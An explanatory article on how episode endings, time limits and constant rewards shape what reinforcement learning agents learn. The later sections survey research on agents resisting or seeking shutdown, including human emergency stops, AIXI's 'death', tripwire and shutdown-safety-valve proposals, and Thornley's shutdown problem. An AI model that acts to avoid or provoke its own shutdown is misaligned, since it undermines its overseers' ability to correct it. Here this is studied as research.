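# How episode endings and time limits act as rewards in reinforcement learning

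## How an episode ends and what the ending is worth

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a physical machine. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Training usually proceeds in episodes. An episode is one run of the agent, from a start state until something ends the run and resets the environment. The rule for ending a run determines how much reward the agent can still collect, so the rule acts as a reward itself.

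### A walking robot

Walker2d, a two-legged robot in a physics simulator, is a convenient example. It comes with Gymnasium, a widely used open-source collection of training environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. At each step the agent receives the state, s, which describes the robot's posture and motion, and chooses an action, a, which sets how hard to drive each joint. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

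Under the Farama Foundation's listed defaults, the reward has three parts. The robot gets an alive bonus of 1 for every step on which it counts as healthy, meaning roughly upright. It also gets a reward for moving forward, with a weight of 1, and a small penalty for motor effort, with a weight of 0.001.

A run ends when the robot falls or after 1000 steps, whichever comes first. The environment treats the robot as fallen if its torso height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 or its torso angle leaves the range from −1 to 1. A learning algorithm has to treat these two endings differently because of how it counts future rewards.

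### Return, value and the critic

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step on, with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route scores slightly higher. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

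The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from s if it keeps following its current policy. Suppose a well-trained walker earns 3 per step on average and never falls. The value of a mid-stride state is about 300 for this walker. For a beginner that starts from the same posture, earns 1 per step and falls after 20 steps, the value is about 18. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state, and it rises as the agent improves.

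Nobody hands the algorithm these numbers. Many algorithms train a second function, the critic, to estimate them. One way to teach the critic is to wait until a run is over and add up the rewards that actually came. Another needs only a single step. The agent moves from s to a next state s′ and receives r, and the algorithm forms the target

r + γV(s′)

and nudges its estimate of V(s) towards it. If the critic currently rates s at 290, the step pays 3 and the critic rates s′ at 300, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300, and the estimate for s goes up. Using the critic's own estimate in place of rewards that have not yet come in is bootstrapping. Some algorithms learn a value for each pair of state and action, written Q(s, a), and put the value of the best next action where V(s′) stands, but the logic is the same.

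### Termination multiplies the future by zero

When the robot falls and the run stops, no further rewards arrive, and the target needs something in the place of V(s′). The usual convention supplies an imaginary state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself and pays zero from then on. The sum for the return still runs on forever, but every term after the ending is zero. The value of the absorbing state is zero too, so the target shrinks to

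r

and nothing else.

*ReBound* (2026), a paper on training agents to drive fast, gives the standard learning target for a car that must not crash: r + γ(1 − c) times the best next Q-value, where c is 1 if the step caused a collision and 0 otherwise. A critic trained on this target estimates the return up to the first collision, leaving out any rewards or penalties the car would have received afterwards.

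The absorbing state is only a bookkeeping device. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) shows this with a chain of three states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and moving right from the last state finishes the task. One can add an extra state after the last one, where the agent stays forever at zero reward, or send the agent straight back to the first state and set the discount to zero on that transition alone. The values are the same because, in either case, nothing after the ending adds to the return.

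### What the agent loses or gains

The algorithm's learning target is r + γV(s′) if the episode continues from s′, and r if it terminates there. The difference is γV(s′), which is V(s′) discounted by one step. Terminating at s′ therefore produces the same target as continuing and giving the agent a one-time reward of −V(s′) at s′.

Ending an episode in a state worth V takes V away from the agent. This acts as a penalty when V is positive and as a reward when V is negative, because the agent then escapes a loss. The effect doesn't appear in the reward code, and its size depends on the agent's skill. Halting the walker in mid-stride takes 18 from the beginner and 300 from the expert. The size also depends on the discount factor: at γ = 0.999, the expert's 3 per step adds up to 3000, so the same ending takes away ten times as much.

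To decide whether to end runs at a certain state, a designer needs V to be the value of continuing from that state. Suppose a walker's torso has just sunk to 0.79. If it could have caught itself and walked on, V may be large, and the rule loses nearly all of it. If it would only have lain on the floor earning nothing, V is about zero and the rule changes little, since the fall itself already lost the reward. If the motors would have kept running at a small penalty, V is slightly negative and the rule removes that penalty. Ordinary training data can't show which case holds while the rule is in force, because no run continues past that point.

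An action that ends the episode gives the agent its immediate reward and zero afterward. An action that continues the episode gives its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. If the immediate rewards are equal and every possible next state has a negative value, the agent does better by ending the episode.

Experiments have shown episode endings acting as both rewards and penalties. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can halt a robot policy with an emergency stop. The researchers ended the episode at each stop and set the reward for interventions to zero, so any penalty for being stopped could only come from the ending itself. The policy still learned to avoid stops, but it drifted from its earlier behaviour despite a separate term meant to keep it close, and its success rate collapsed.

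*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots how different control settings score on a simulated inverted pendulum. When rewards could be negative, early termination created a false optimum in the plot, a setting that scored well because ending the run quickly avoided further negative rewards. The same arithmetic applies to tasks of any size. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, shows the same dependence on the sign of the reward in a task with only three states.

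### Termination and truncation

A robot that falls over has failed at walking. But the designer set the 1000-step limit only for convenience, and a robot in mid-stride at step 1000 could keep walking just as it could at step 500.

An episode terminates when it reaches an ending that belongs to the task, after which the future is worth zero. If something outside the task cuts the episode off, it is truncated, and the future still counts although nobody observes it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes the two by whether the condition that ends the episode is part of the Markov decision process, the formal description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

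The targets follow from the definitions:

- at a termination, r;
- at a truncation, r + γV(s′), where s′ is the last state the agent reached.

For the expert walker at step 1000, that means a target of 3 if the algorithm treats the limit as a termination and 300 if it treats it as a truncation. If the limit is treated as a truncation, it distorts the target only through the critic's error in estimating the value of s′. That error can matter. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any ending that the environment did not cause, but they add that the method needs reliable predictions, which in turn need enough exploration. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this treatment as standard practice among algorithms that learn from stored experience.

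The remedy requires a critic. An algorithm that only sums the rewards it received has no estimate of the rewards it would have received later, so it treats a truncated run like a terminated one. In *rl-triton* (2026), a library of routines for these calculations, the routines that bootstrap use zero as the next value after a termination and a value the caller supplies after a truncation. The routines that only sum rewards restart the sum after either kind of ending.

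The same library distinguishes both kinds of ending from the end of a data-collection window. Algorithms often collect experience in windows of fixed length, and a window can end while the robot is still walking. The episode continues in the next window, so the estimated return must still include the value of the next state.

### Five causes and the questions they raise

Why a run stopped does not always decide how to count it, but it tells the designer what to ask.

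**The agent reaches the goal.** rldurham's *BipedalWalker*, a course page on a different two-legged robot, describes an episode that terminates when the robot passes the far end of the terrain. Reaching the goal forfeits every reward the agent could still have collected. If ordinary steps give high rewards, the agent can collect more by staying just short of the goal than by reaching it.

**The agent fails.** Walker2d ends the episode when the walker falls, with no explicit penalty. BipedalWalker also ends the episode but deducts 100. The total loss, including the reward the agent would have earned by continuing, should be judged against the seriousness of the failure. The expert walker already loses about 300 by falling without a penalty, and a deduction of 100 would raise that to about 400. If an agent's rewards are mostly negative, failing may leave it better off by ending the episode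 early.

**A deadline in the task runs out.** If the task is to get as far as possible in 1000 steps, the limit is a real ending, and the Farama Foundation counts it as a termination. It then matters whether the agent observes the time left. The expert's posture is worth 300 early in the run but only about 29 with ten steps to go, and a critic whose only input is the posture cannot predict both values.

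**A training time limit runs out.** This limit has nothing to do with the task. Designers use it to reset the environment often and expose the agent to varied situations. If the learning code stops bootstrapping at the limit, the course notes *time limits* explain, an agent in the same state sometimes continues and receives later reward and sometimes gets nothing, for no reason found in the state. Gymnasium reports terminations and truncations through separate flags so that code can tell them apart.

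**A person stops the run.** Papers treat this case differently. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an overseer who ends episodes according to a cost the agent cannot see, sending the agent to a terminal state that gives no reward. Since ordinary rewards in that model lie between 0 and 1, a stop can never raise the agent's return and will usually lower it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* argues against marking a stop as terminal, because termination changes how the environment behaves, which its theory assumes is constant. The designer has to decide whether the agent should learn to avoid being stopped and, if so, how strongly.

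Some events could count as either termination or truncation. A robot that leaves its permitted area may have failed, or it may only have reached the edge of the available space. The Farama Foundation classifies this case as truncation because the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. For a delivery robot that must stay off the road, leaving the area would be a failure, and the designer would want the agent to lose its future reward.

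## Checking whether the rewards make the agent seek or avoid the end

A designer can often work out before training whether an agent will collect more reward by ending an episode or prolonging it. To do this, they need the reward on an ordinary step, the reward on the last step, the discount factor and a rough idea of how long episodes last under different behaviours. This check matters most when the reward includes a constant, which looks harmless but often gives the agent an unintended reason to end or prolong the episode.

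### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers commonly add a step penalty, a fixed negative reward at every step, to make the agent hurry. Another common constant is the alive bonus, a fixed positive reward such as Walker2d's 1 per step. Neither distinguishes a good action from a bad one within a step, but both can change what the agent learns when its actions affect how long the episode lasts.

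Take an episode of T steps and add a constant c to each reward. The return rises from G to

G + c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The added term depends only on the length of the episode. If every episode lasts 1000 steps, every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same holds if no episode ever ends, since every policy then gains c/(1 − γ). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the exact condition: adding a constant leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible runs from each state have the same length.

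When episodes can differ in length, adding a positive constant c to the reward at every step favours long episodes (survival bias), and adding a negative one favours short episodes (termination bias). With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the constant adds 4.9 to the return over 5 steps, 86.6 over 200 steps and 100 over an endless episode.

### A walker that does better by falling

Suppose a walking robot has to reach a marker 200 steps away. Reaching it ends the episode and pays 10. Every step costs 1, and γ is 0.99. A fall also ends the episode, with no penalty beyond the cost of the step. Walking to the marker returns

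−(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/0.01 + 0.99¹⁹⁹ × 10 ≈ −86.6 + 1.4 = −85.2

and falling at step 5 returns

−(1 − 0.99⁵)/0.01 ≈ −4.9

Falling gives the higher return, by about 80. Discounting over 200 steps shrinks the reward of 10 to 1.4, while most of the step penalties come early and count nearly in full. An algorithm that maximises this return will teach the robot to fall over as soon as it can.

Changing the step reward by a constant changes which behaviour is best:

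| Reward per step | Fall at step 5 | Reach the marker at step 200 | Never end | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.9 | −85.2 | −100 | fall |
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | reach the marker |
| +1 | 4.9 | 88.0 | 100 | never end |

Only the rewards in the middle row lead the agent to learn the intended task. In the bottom row, the agent does best by staying short of the marker forever. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes the same reversal in a goal task with a constant reward per step, where any positive step reward makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. Here the reward of 10 at the marker offsets small positive step rewards, so the optimal policy avoids the marker only when the step reward exceeds about 0.1.

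The designer can make walking the better choice while keeping the step penalty of 1 by penalizing falls. Discounting reduces a penalty P at step 5 to 0.99⁴ × P, or about 0.96P, so P has to exceed about 84. The designer could instead raise the reward at the marker above about 604, or cut the step penalty below about 0.017.

The figure of 84 holds for a robot that already walks well. A half-trained robot that needs 400 steps to reach the marker has an expected return of −98.0 for the walk, so the fall penalty has to exceed 97. For a robot that can't yet reach the marker, it has to exceed 99. A penalty tuned to the finished behaviour can therefore be too small at the start of training, and the agent may learn to fall before it learns that walking gives a higher return.

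### How large a terminal reward has to be

A terminal reward is a one-off reward or penalty at the step that ends the episode. Two bounds on it require knowing only the smallest and largest possible step rewards, r_min and r_max, about the task. An agent that continues forever collects a discounted total between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ).

If r_min is negative and the penalty for ending exceeds |r_min|/(1 − γ), ending is worse than any way of continuing, so an agent that can continue will do so. In the example this bound is 100. If the reward for ending exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), ending is better than any way of continuing, so the agent will end the episode at the first chance. Between the two bounds, whether the agent seeks or avoids the end depends on the rewards it can actually get.

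When every step pays the same reward r, the comparison is exact. Let F be the value of the state the agent enters when the episode ends after T steps. The return is

r/(1 − γ) + γᵀ × (F − r/(1 − γ))

Because γᵀ shrinks as T grows, longer episodes are better when F is below r/(1 − γ), and shorter ones are better when F is above it. Several classic test problems have this form. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and receives 1 per step, and every early ending is a failure. In MountainCar, the agent drives a weak car up a hill and receives −1 per step, and the only early ending is success. With F at zero, these rewards make the agent avoid the end in CartPole and seek it in MountainCar, as intended.

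*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) proves results for such constant-reward tasks and recommends treating the value of the terminal state as a setting to tune. The designer should lower it when step rewards are positive, so that the agent stays away from the end, and raise it when they are negative, so that the agent reaches the end sooner. This is good advice for a task whose endings are all bad or all good, but the walker's episode can end with a fall or with reaching the marker. Raising the value of every terminal state would make falling more attractive too, so the two endings need separate values.

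The bound of |r_min|/(1 − γ) also assumes that the agent can still choose. A robot that is already toppling can't, and the choice that mattered came some steps earlier, when the penalty was further away and counted for less. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how much this adds. They call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation, and they assume that the violation then comes within H steps. Their unsafe states are absorbing and pay −C at every step for ever. For tasks without randomness, they prove that every safe action scores higher than every unsafe one if

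C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

An unsafe state then has a value of −C/(1 − γ). Setting H to 0 gives back the simple bound. With step rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, the required loss rises from 100 to about 111 when H is 10, and to about 273 when H is 100. The increase is much larger at a lower discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the simple bound is only 10, but the required loss is about 376,000 when H is 100. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also concludes that a finite threshold exists, that it depends exponentially on the time to failure, and that it can be extremely large when the discount factor is low.

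Random transitions raise the threshold further. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies undiscounted tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe endings. In one example with four states, every step gives a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away, so the best policy heads for the unsafe state until the penalty there exceeds 2. If the last step towards the goal sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was, each failed try adds another −1, and the penalty has to be larger to stop the agent from entering the unsafe state to escape those losses.

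Their general formula multiplies the gap between the highest and lowest rewards by the longest expected time to an ending, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect where it ends up. They prove that a penalty larger than this always makes the best policy as safe as possible. Their claim that any smaller penalty leaves it unsafe is too strong as stated, because an agent one step from a goal worth 100 will go there without any penalty, even though the formula gives a large one. The formula is better read as an upper bound on the penalty needed when the designer knows nothing about how attractive the safe route is.

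### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair for the walker is to delete the step penalty. Discounting already favours quick routes, as the middle row of the table shows. But the preference is weak at long distances. From 200 steps away, the discounted reward for reaching the marker is only 1.4, and the agent gets no reward signal until it first reaches the marker by chance.

**A failure penalty** keeps the step penalty and is easy to add. If it is too small, the agent still falls on purpose, and if it is too large, the agent may stop trying to walk. Suppose a robot reaches the marker at step 200 in four tries out of five and otherwise falls at step 100. Standing still forever returns −100. With a fall penalty of 100, trying to walk returns about −88, so trying is better. With a fall penalty of 300, trying returns about −103, so the robot does better by standing still.

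Experiments show the same trade-off. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with a patch of lava and varied the penalty for entering it between 0 and 5. Agents with small penalties walked into the lava and ended their episodes early, while agents with large penalties took longer to train. In a simulated navigation task, their method led to far fewer collisions than three standard algorithms but earned lower returns, and they report that its policies are very risk-averse. Thomas and colleagues varied C by hand in simulated robot tasks and found that a larger C led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower learning.

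A large penalty also makes the critic harder to train. If the state after a fall is worth −273 and the values of ordinary actions differ by about 1, a 10% error in the value of the fall is about 27, far larger than the differences the critic needs to get right. Critics usually train on squared error, so the rare falls can dominate the updates.

**An alive bonus** acts as a failure penalty. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a fall reduces the agent's discounted return by up to 100, because the agent loses every later bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from three standard robot tasks so that the task reward would not already include the safety objective they wanted to test. The drawback of a bonus is that it also rewards the robot for standing still.

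**Episodes of fixed length** remove the problem because adding a constant to the reward then changes every return by the same amount. If the robot falls at step 5, it lies on the floor until step 1000 and receives −1 at every step. The designer also has to decide what reward the robot gets after it reaches the marker. If the step penalty continues, the return for arriving is only 1.4 higher than for lying on the floor. If the penalty stops, the return is −85.2 for arriving and −100 for lying on the floor. Fixed lengths waste simulation, since a robot that falls at step 5 spends the other 995 steps lying down. On a physical robot, running the motors after a fall may not be possible. Fixed lengths are still often used in work that learns rewards from people's judgements, where the data don't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023)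 suggests that poor results with varying lengths may partly explain why fixed lengths are common.

**An explicit reward for the absorbing state** gives the same result without simulating the floor. The designer decides what the agent would earn per step after each kind of ending, say −1 after a fall and 0 after arrival, and the learning target at an ending becomes

r + γ × r_abs/(1 − γ)

where r_abs is the chosen reward per step. For a fall this adds −99 to the last reward. Thomas and colleagues do this in their algorithm, whose critic uses −C/(1 − γ) as the value of an unsafe state where an ordinary critic would use zero.

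This repair works because it lets the constant continue after the end. The reason comes from the theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. A potential is a function Φ that gives every state a score, and potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such additions leave the best policies unchanged in tasks that never end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem with the condition that, in episodic tasks, whatever the shaping leaves over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state. A constant c on every step is the same as a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and that potential is not zero at the end. A step penalty therefore matches shaping that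 meets the condition on every step except the last.

The explicit terminal reward depends on the discount factor. The penalty for a fall is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, so a designer who changes γ without updating the terminal reward changes the task. With an explicit reward, the designer also has to choose a value for the time after a fall, which otherwise defaults to zero.

### Death as a state that pays zero

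The same problem appears in the theory of idealised agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a fully general learner, which no real computer can run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Some of those programs stop producing output, and no procedure can exclude them all, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

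Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. Their Theorem 5 proves that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to an environment in which the missing probability leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. The proof relies on value being a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities. The terms after death add nothing to this sum in either environment, because the probabilities are missing in the first and the rewards are zero in the second.

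Their next two theorems concern an agent that already knows its true environment. Theorem 7 assumes that rewards are bounded and never negative. The agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because death is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. Theorem 8 assumes that all rewards are negative. The agent will take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if one is available, because 0 is more than any negative value. Both proofs also assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero. *DERAIL*'s three-state tasks are small examples of both cases. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or step into a terminal state, and every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other.

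The result surprised Martin and colleagues because it seems to contradict the standard fact that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, normally leaves the best policy unchanged. But adding a constant is safe only if every policy collects it at every step, and a dead agent collects nothing. The reward for death stays at an implicit 0 while all the others shift. Multiplying is still harmless because it leaves that 0 unchanged.

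Theorems 7 and 8 apply only when death is certain. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where death is a risk. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the episode ends with probability one half before the reward arrives. The weight of future rewards halves at every step. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

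An agent that has to learn its environment behaves differently. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a risk, it shifts its belief away from the risky environment and towards a version in which nothing can kill it. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying along the path it actually takes falls to zero, even if the true chance does not. Only its own death could correct this estimate, and it can't learn from that. Ordinary episodic training does not have this problem, because the algorithm can learn from a fall and reset the environment.

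Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. An agent can act under this ignorance by assuming the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the death and ignorance interpretations give the same values. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever, so the risky policy has a value of 4/3, which is higher than the safe policy's value.

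Assuming the worst also restores the usual invariance to adding a constant to the rewards, because the constant shifts the worst reward too. In a training environment, this corresponds to an absorbing state that gives a reward of r_min at every step, so the agent can never do better by ending the episode. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify this pessimism.

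### The tripwire proposal

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose a safety mechanism based on Theorem 8. A tripwire shuts an AI system down when it shows signs of a dangerous ability. Existing designs have to specify those signs in advance, and a sufficiently intelligent system might get round them. An agent with negative rewards would need no list of signs, because it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that seeks its own destruction is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

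The theorem supports only part of this proposal. It covers an agent that knows its environment and has an action that ends everything immediately. The proposal concerns an agent that has to find or build such an action over many steps, and the theorem doesn't limit what the agent does to the world in the meantime. The results on learning agents raise another doubt, because an agent that has survived many risks assigns a probability approaching zero to dying on its present path. Whether it still recognises a way to destroy itself depends on its beliefs about actions it has never tried.

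*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks to shut itself down is fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of doing its work. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) still propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that reinforcement learning could produce such systems and that they would act as tripwires for dangerous abilities.

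Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to make the agent useful by giving it a second objective, which it pursues only if it fails to shut itself down. He imagines an inner enclosure weak enough that a system with any worrying ability would escape and reach a shutdown button just outside, and an outer enclosure that is as strong as possible. He warns that the system might shut itself down destructively, delay while it rearranges the world to make sure it succeeds, or launch other AI systems first. People might also come to depend on it for years before it finds the way out.

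Conitzer's informal proof that no dangerous system would ever be built needs strong assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is already enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer presents these assumptions to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. Like Martin and colleagues, he offers an argument but no experiment.

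*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose training rewards steps towards being shut down as if they were valuable in themselves. The agent may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting these rewards, much as an agent with a positive step reward hovers near its goal. Potential-based shaping would remove this particular incentive, because an agent gains nothing from the shaping reward by repeating a loop of states.

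A designer might want an agent that is neutral about when its episode ends, but neutrality is hard to get. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The difficulty appears even with a constant reward of r per step, where the agent is indifferent to the length of its episode only if ending is worth exactly r/(1 − γ). It seeks the end if ending is worth more than that and avoids it if ending is worth less.

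## Ending the episode when the goal is reached

For a task with a goal, the designer usually ends the episode at the goal and picks one of two reward designs that favour early arrival. One gives a reward only on the step that reaches the goal and relies on discounting to make a later arrival worth less. The other gives a penalty of 1 on every step until the agent arrives.

### A goal reward and a step penalty

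Suppose the agent reaches the goal on step T. A goal reward of R returns γᵀ⁻¹R. A step penalty of 1 returns −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 equals

99 × 0.99ᵀ⁻¹ − 100

This is the return from a goal reward of 99, minus 100. An agent that never arrives gets 0 with the goal reward and −100 with the step penalty. Every policy's return is therefore 100 lower with the step penalty, so the best policy is the same under both designs. The step penalty needs no separate reward at the goal because avoiding all later penalties is worth 99 at the step when the agent arrives. Any other ending also avoids the later penalties and is worth the same 99, which is why the walker with a step penalty did better by falling.

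A goal reward and a step penalty can both favour a gamble over a safe route. Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 100 steps or a 10-step route past a staircase, where it falls half the time and stays stuck at the bottom without the episode ending. At γ = 0.99, the risky route has the higher expected return under both designs: 0.46 against 0.37 with a goal reward of 1, and −54.8 against −63.4 with a penalty of 1 per step. Without discounting, the step penalty favours the safe route, because its return is −100 and the risky route's expected return is minus infinity.

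*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) shows that, in general, an undiscounted step penalty guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal whenever some plan can. Neither a step penalty nor a goal reward guarantees this once the agent discounts, because discounting acts like optimism about uncertain outcomes. The undiscounted step penalty is awkward to train with, though, because a policy that might never reach the goal can have a value of minus infinity, which a critic can't represent.

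### Before the first success

The two designs differ most before the agent first finds the goal. Under a goal reward, every reward is zero until then, so value estimates that started at zero stay there, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Under a step penalty, the estimate for each action the agent tries drops below zero while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried.

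Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, work out the general rule for Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the values Q(s, a), here in a table. Let r be the reward on an ordinary step and Q∞ = r/(1 − γ) the value of collecting it forever. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update after an action changes its estimate by

α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Q₀)

where α is the learning rate. If Q₀ is above Q∞, the estimate falls and the agent explores systematically. If the two are equal, nothing changes and the agent moves at random. If Q₀ is below Q∞, the actions it has already tried look better than the rest, and it goes round in circles. An agent whose estimates start at zero therefore explores under a step penalty and wanders under a goal reward. It circles when every ordinary step gives a positive reward, as an alive bonus does.

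Matignon and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal reward of 1 and 50 runs per setting. With initial estimates above zero, the agent reached the goal sooner in the early trials. But it kept exploring, and after some trials it needed more steps than the agent that had started at random. They report no runs for estimates below zero because the agent took too long to find the goal.

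How much this matters depends on how hard the goal is to find by chance. An agent in a corridor might have to make 20 correct moves in a row to reach the goal, with any wrong move sending it back to the start. If it picks between two actions at random, it needs about 2.1 million steps on average. If the corridor requires 40 correct moves, it needs about 2.2 trillion.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, give a much better bound for Q-learning with a reward of −1 per action and estimates that start at zero. The number of steps it needs to reach a goal grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. They also describe a chain of n states on which any method that starts without knowing the actions' effects can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. So no such method can have a worst case that grows more slowly than n³, though one that learns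 a map needs far fewer steps in some environments.

Earlier work had concluded that uninformed reinforcement learning takes exponentially long on such problems unless the designer adds something to the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalising each action, or changing the initial values, is enough to avoid this. A designer who prefers a goal reward can therefore get the same exploration by setting the initial values high.

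Initial values can also indicate where the goal is. Matignon and colleagues set the initial estimates slightly higher near the goal, and the agent learned much faster in the maze. Walls made these estimates misleading in places, but this did no lasting harm because learning overwrites them. All these results depend on a table that stores a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network spreads each update over many similar states, so untried actions don't reliably keep their high estimates.

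### Hovering near the goal

Designers often add a dense reward, which changes as the agent gets closer to the goal, to guide the agent before it succeeds. Suppose a robot arm receives 0.5 per step while its hand is near the target, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying there forever is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50. If touching the target gives a bonus of 10 and ends the episode, the best policy is to hover beside the target and never touch it.

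The previous section's comparison with r/(1 − γ) also applies to the goal reward. Matignon and colleagues call this value Q∞ and say that a goal reward below it drives the agent away from the goal. The goal-reward design and the step penalty both avoid this problem, but a dense positive reward can easily cause it.

A low discount factor or an unskilled agent can hide the problem. At γ = 0.9, hovering is worth only 5, so the agent prefers the bonus of 10. The two are worth the same at γ = 0.95, and a designer who raises the discount factor past that point to make the agent more far-sighted will teach it to hover instead. Even at γ = 0.99, a beginner that drifts away from the target after 10 steps and then earns nothing gets only about 4.8 from staying, so it takes the bonus. As it learns to hold its position, hovering becomes the better choice, and its success rate may rise and then fall.

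If the agent can observe the deadline, the best policy is to hover until the last step and then touch the target to collect the bonus. This is because hovering for k steps before touching the target returns 50 − 40 × 0.99ᵏ, which grows with k. The delay wouldn't show up in the success rate, but it would show up in the average time to success.

In a second maze test, Matignon and colleagues used a reward that should cause hovering. It rose smoothly to 10 at the goal, with γ = 0.9. In the version that worked best, a square next to the goal gave a reward of about 8.8 per step, so staying there forever would be worth 88. The agent should therefore have avoided ending the trial at the goal, yet it learned to get there quickly. One possible explanation is that the table entry for the goal kept its initial value of 100 because the trial always stopped there. The update rule as printed would then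 add 90 to the reward for arriving. If so, ending the trial was worth far more than the reward function shows, and a correct implementation, which counts the value after the ending as zero, would have produced a different policy.

The simplest remedy is a bonus above 50, the bound from the previous section, or above 500 at γ = 0.999.

Another remedy is to make the dense reward negative, for example minus the distance to the target. An arm that hovers 0.1 away then loses 0.1 per step, or 10 in total, and ending the episode avoids that loss. No bonus is necessary, but every other way of ending the episode also becomes attractive. Distance can also mislead the agent. When Matignon and colleagues used minus the squared distance in their maze, the agent did well at first and then got worse, because it went into dead ends close to the goal and could leave only by making several exploratory moves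 in a row.

A designer can also let the episode continue after success and give a higher reward at the target than beside it. If the reward is 1 per step on the target and 0.5 per step next to it, the arm gets the most reward by moving onto the target and staying there.

### Shaping by a potential

The remaining remedy is to keep the guidance but reward progress instead of position. Potential-based shaping, from the previous section, does this by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of simulated walking, describes this as rewarding an improvement in Φ, whereas ordinary dense rewards give the agent the current value of Φ.

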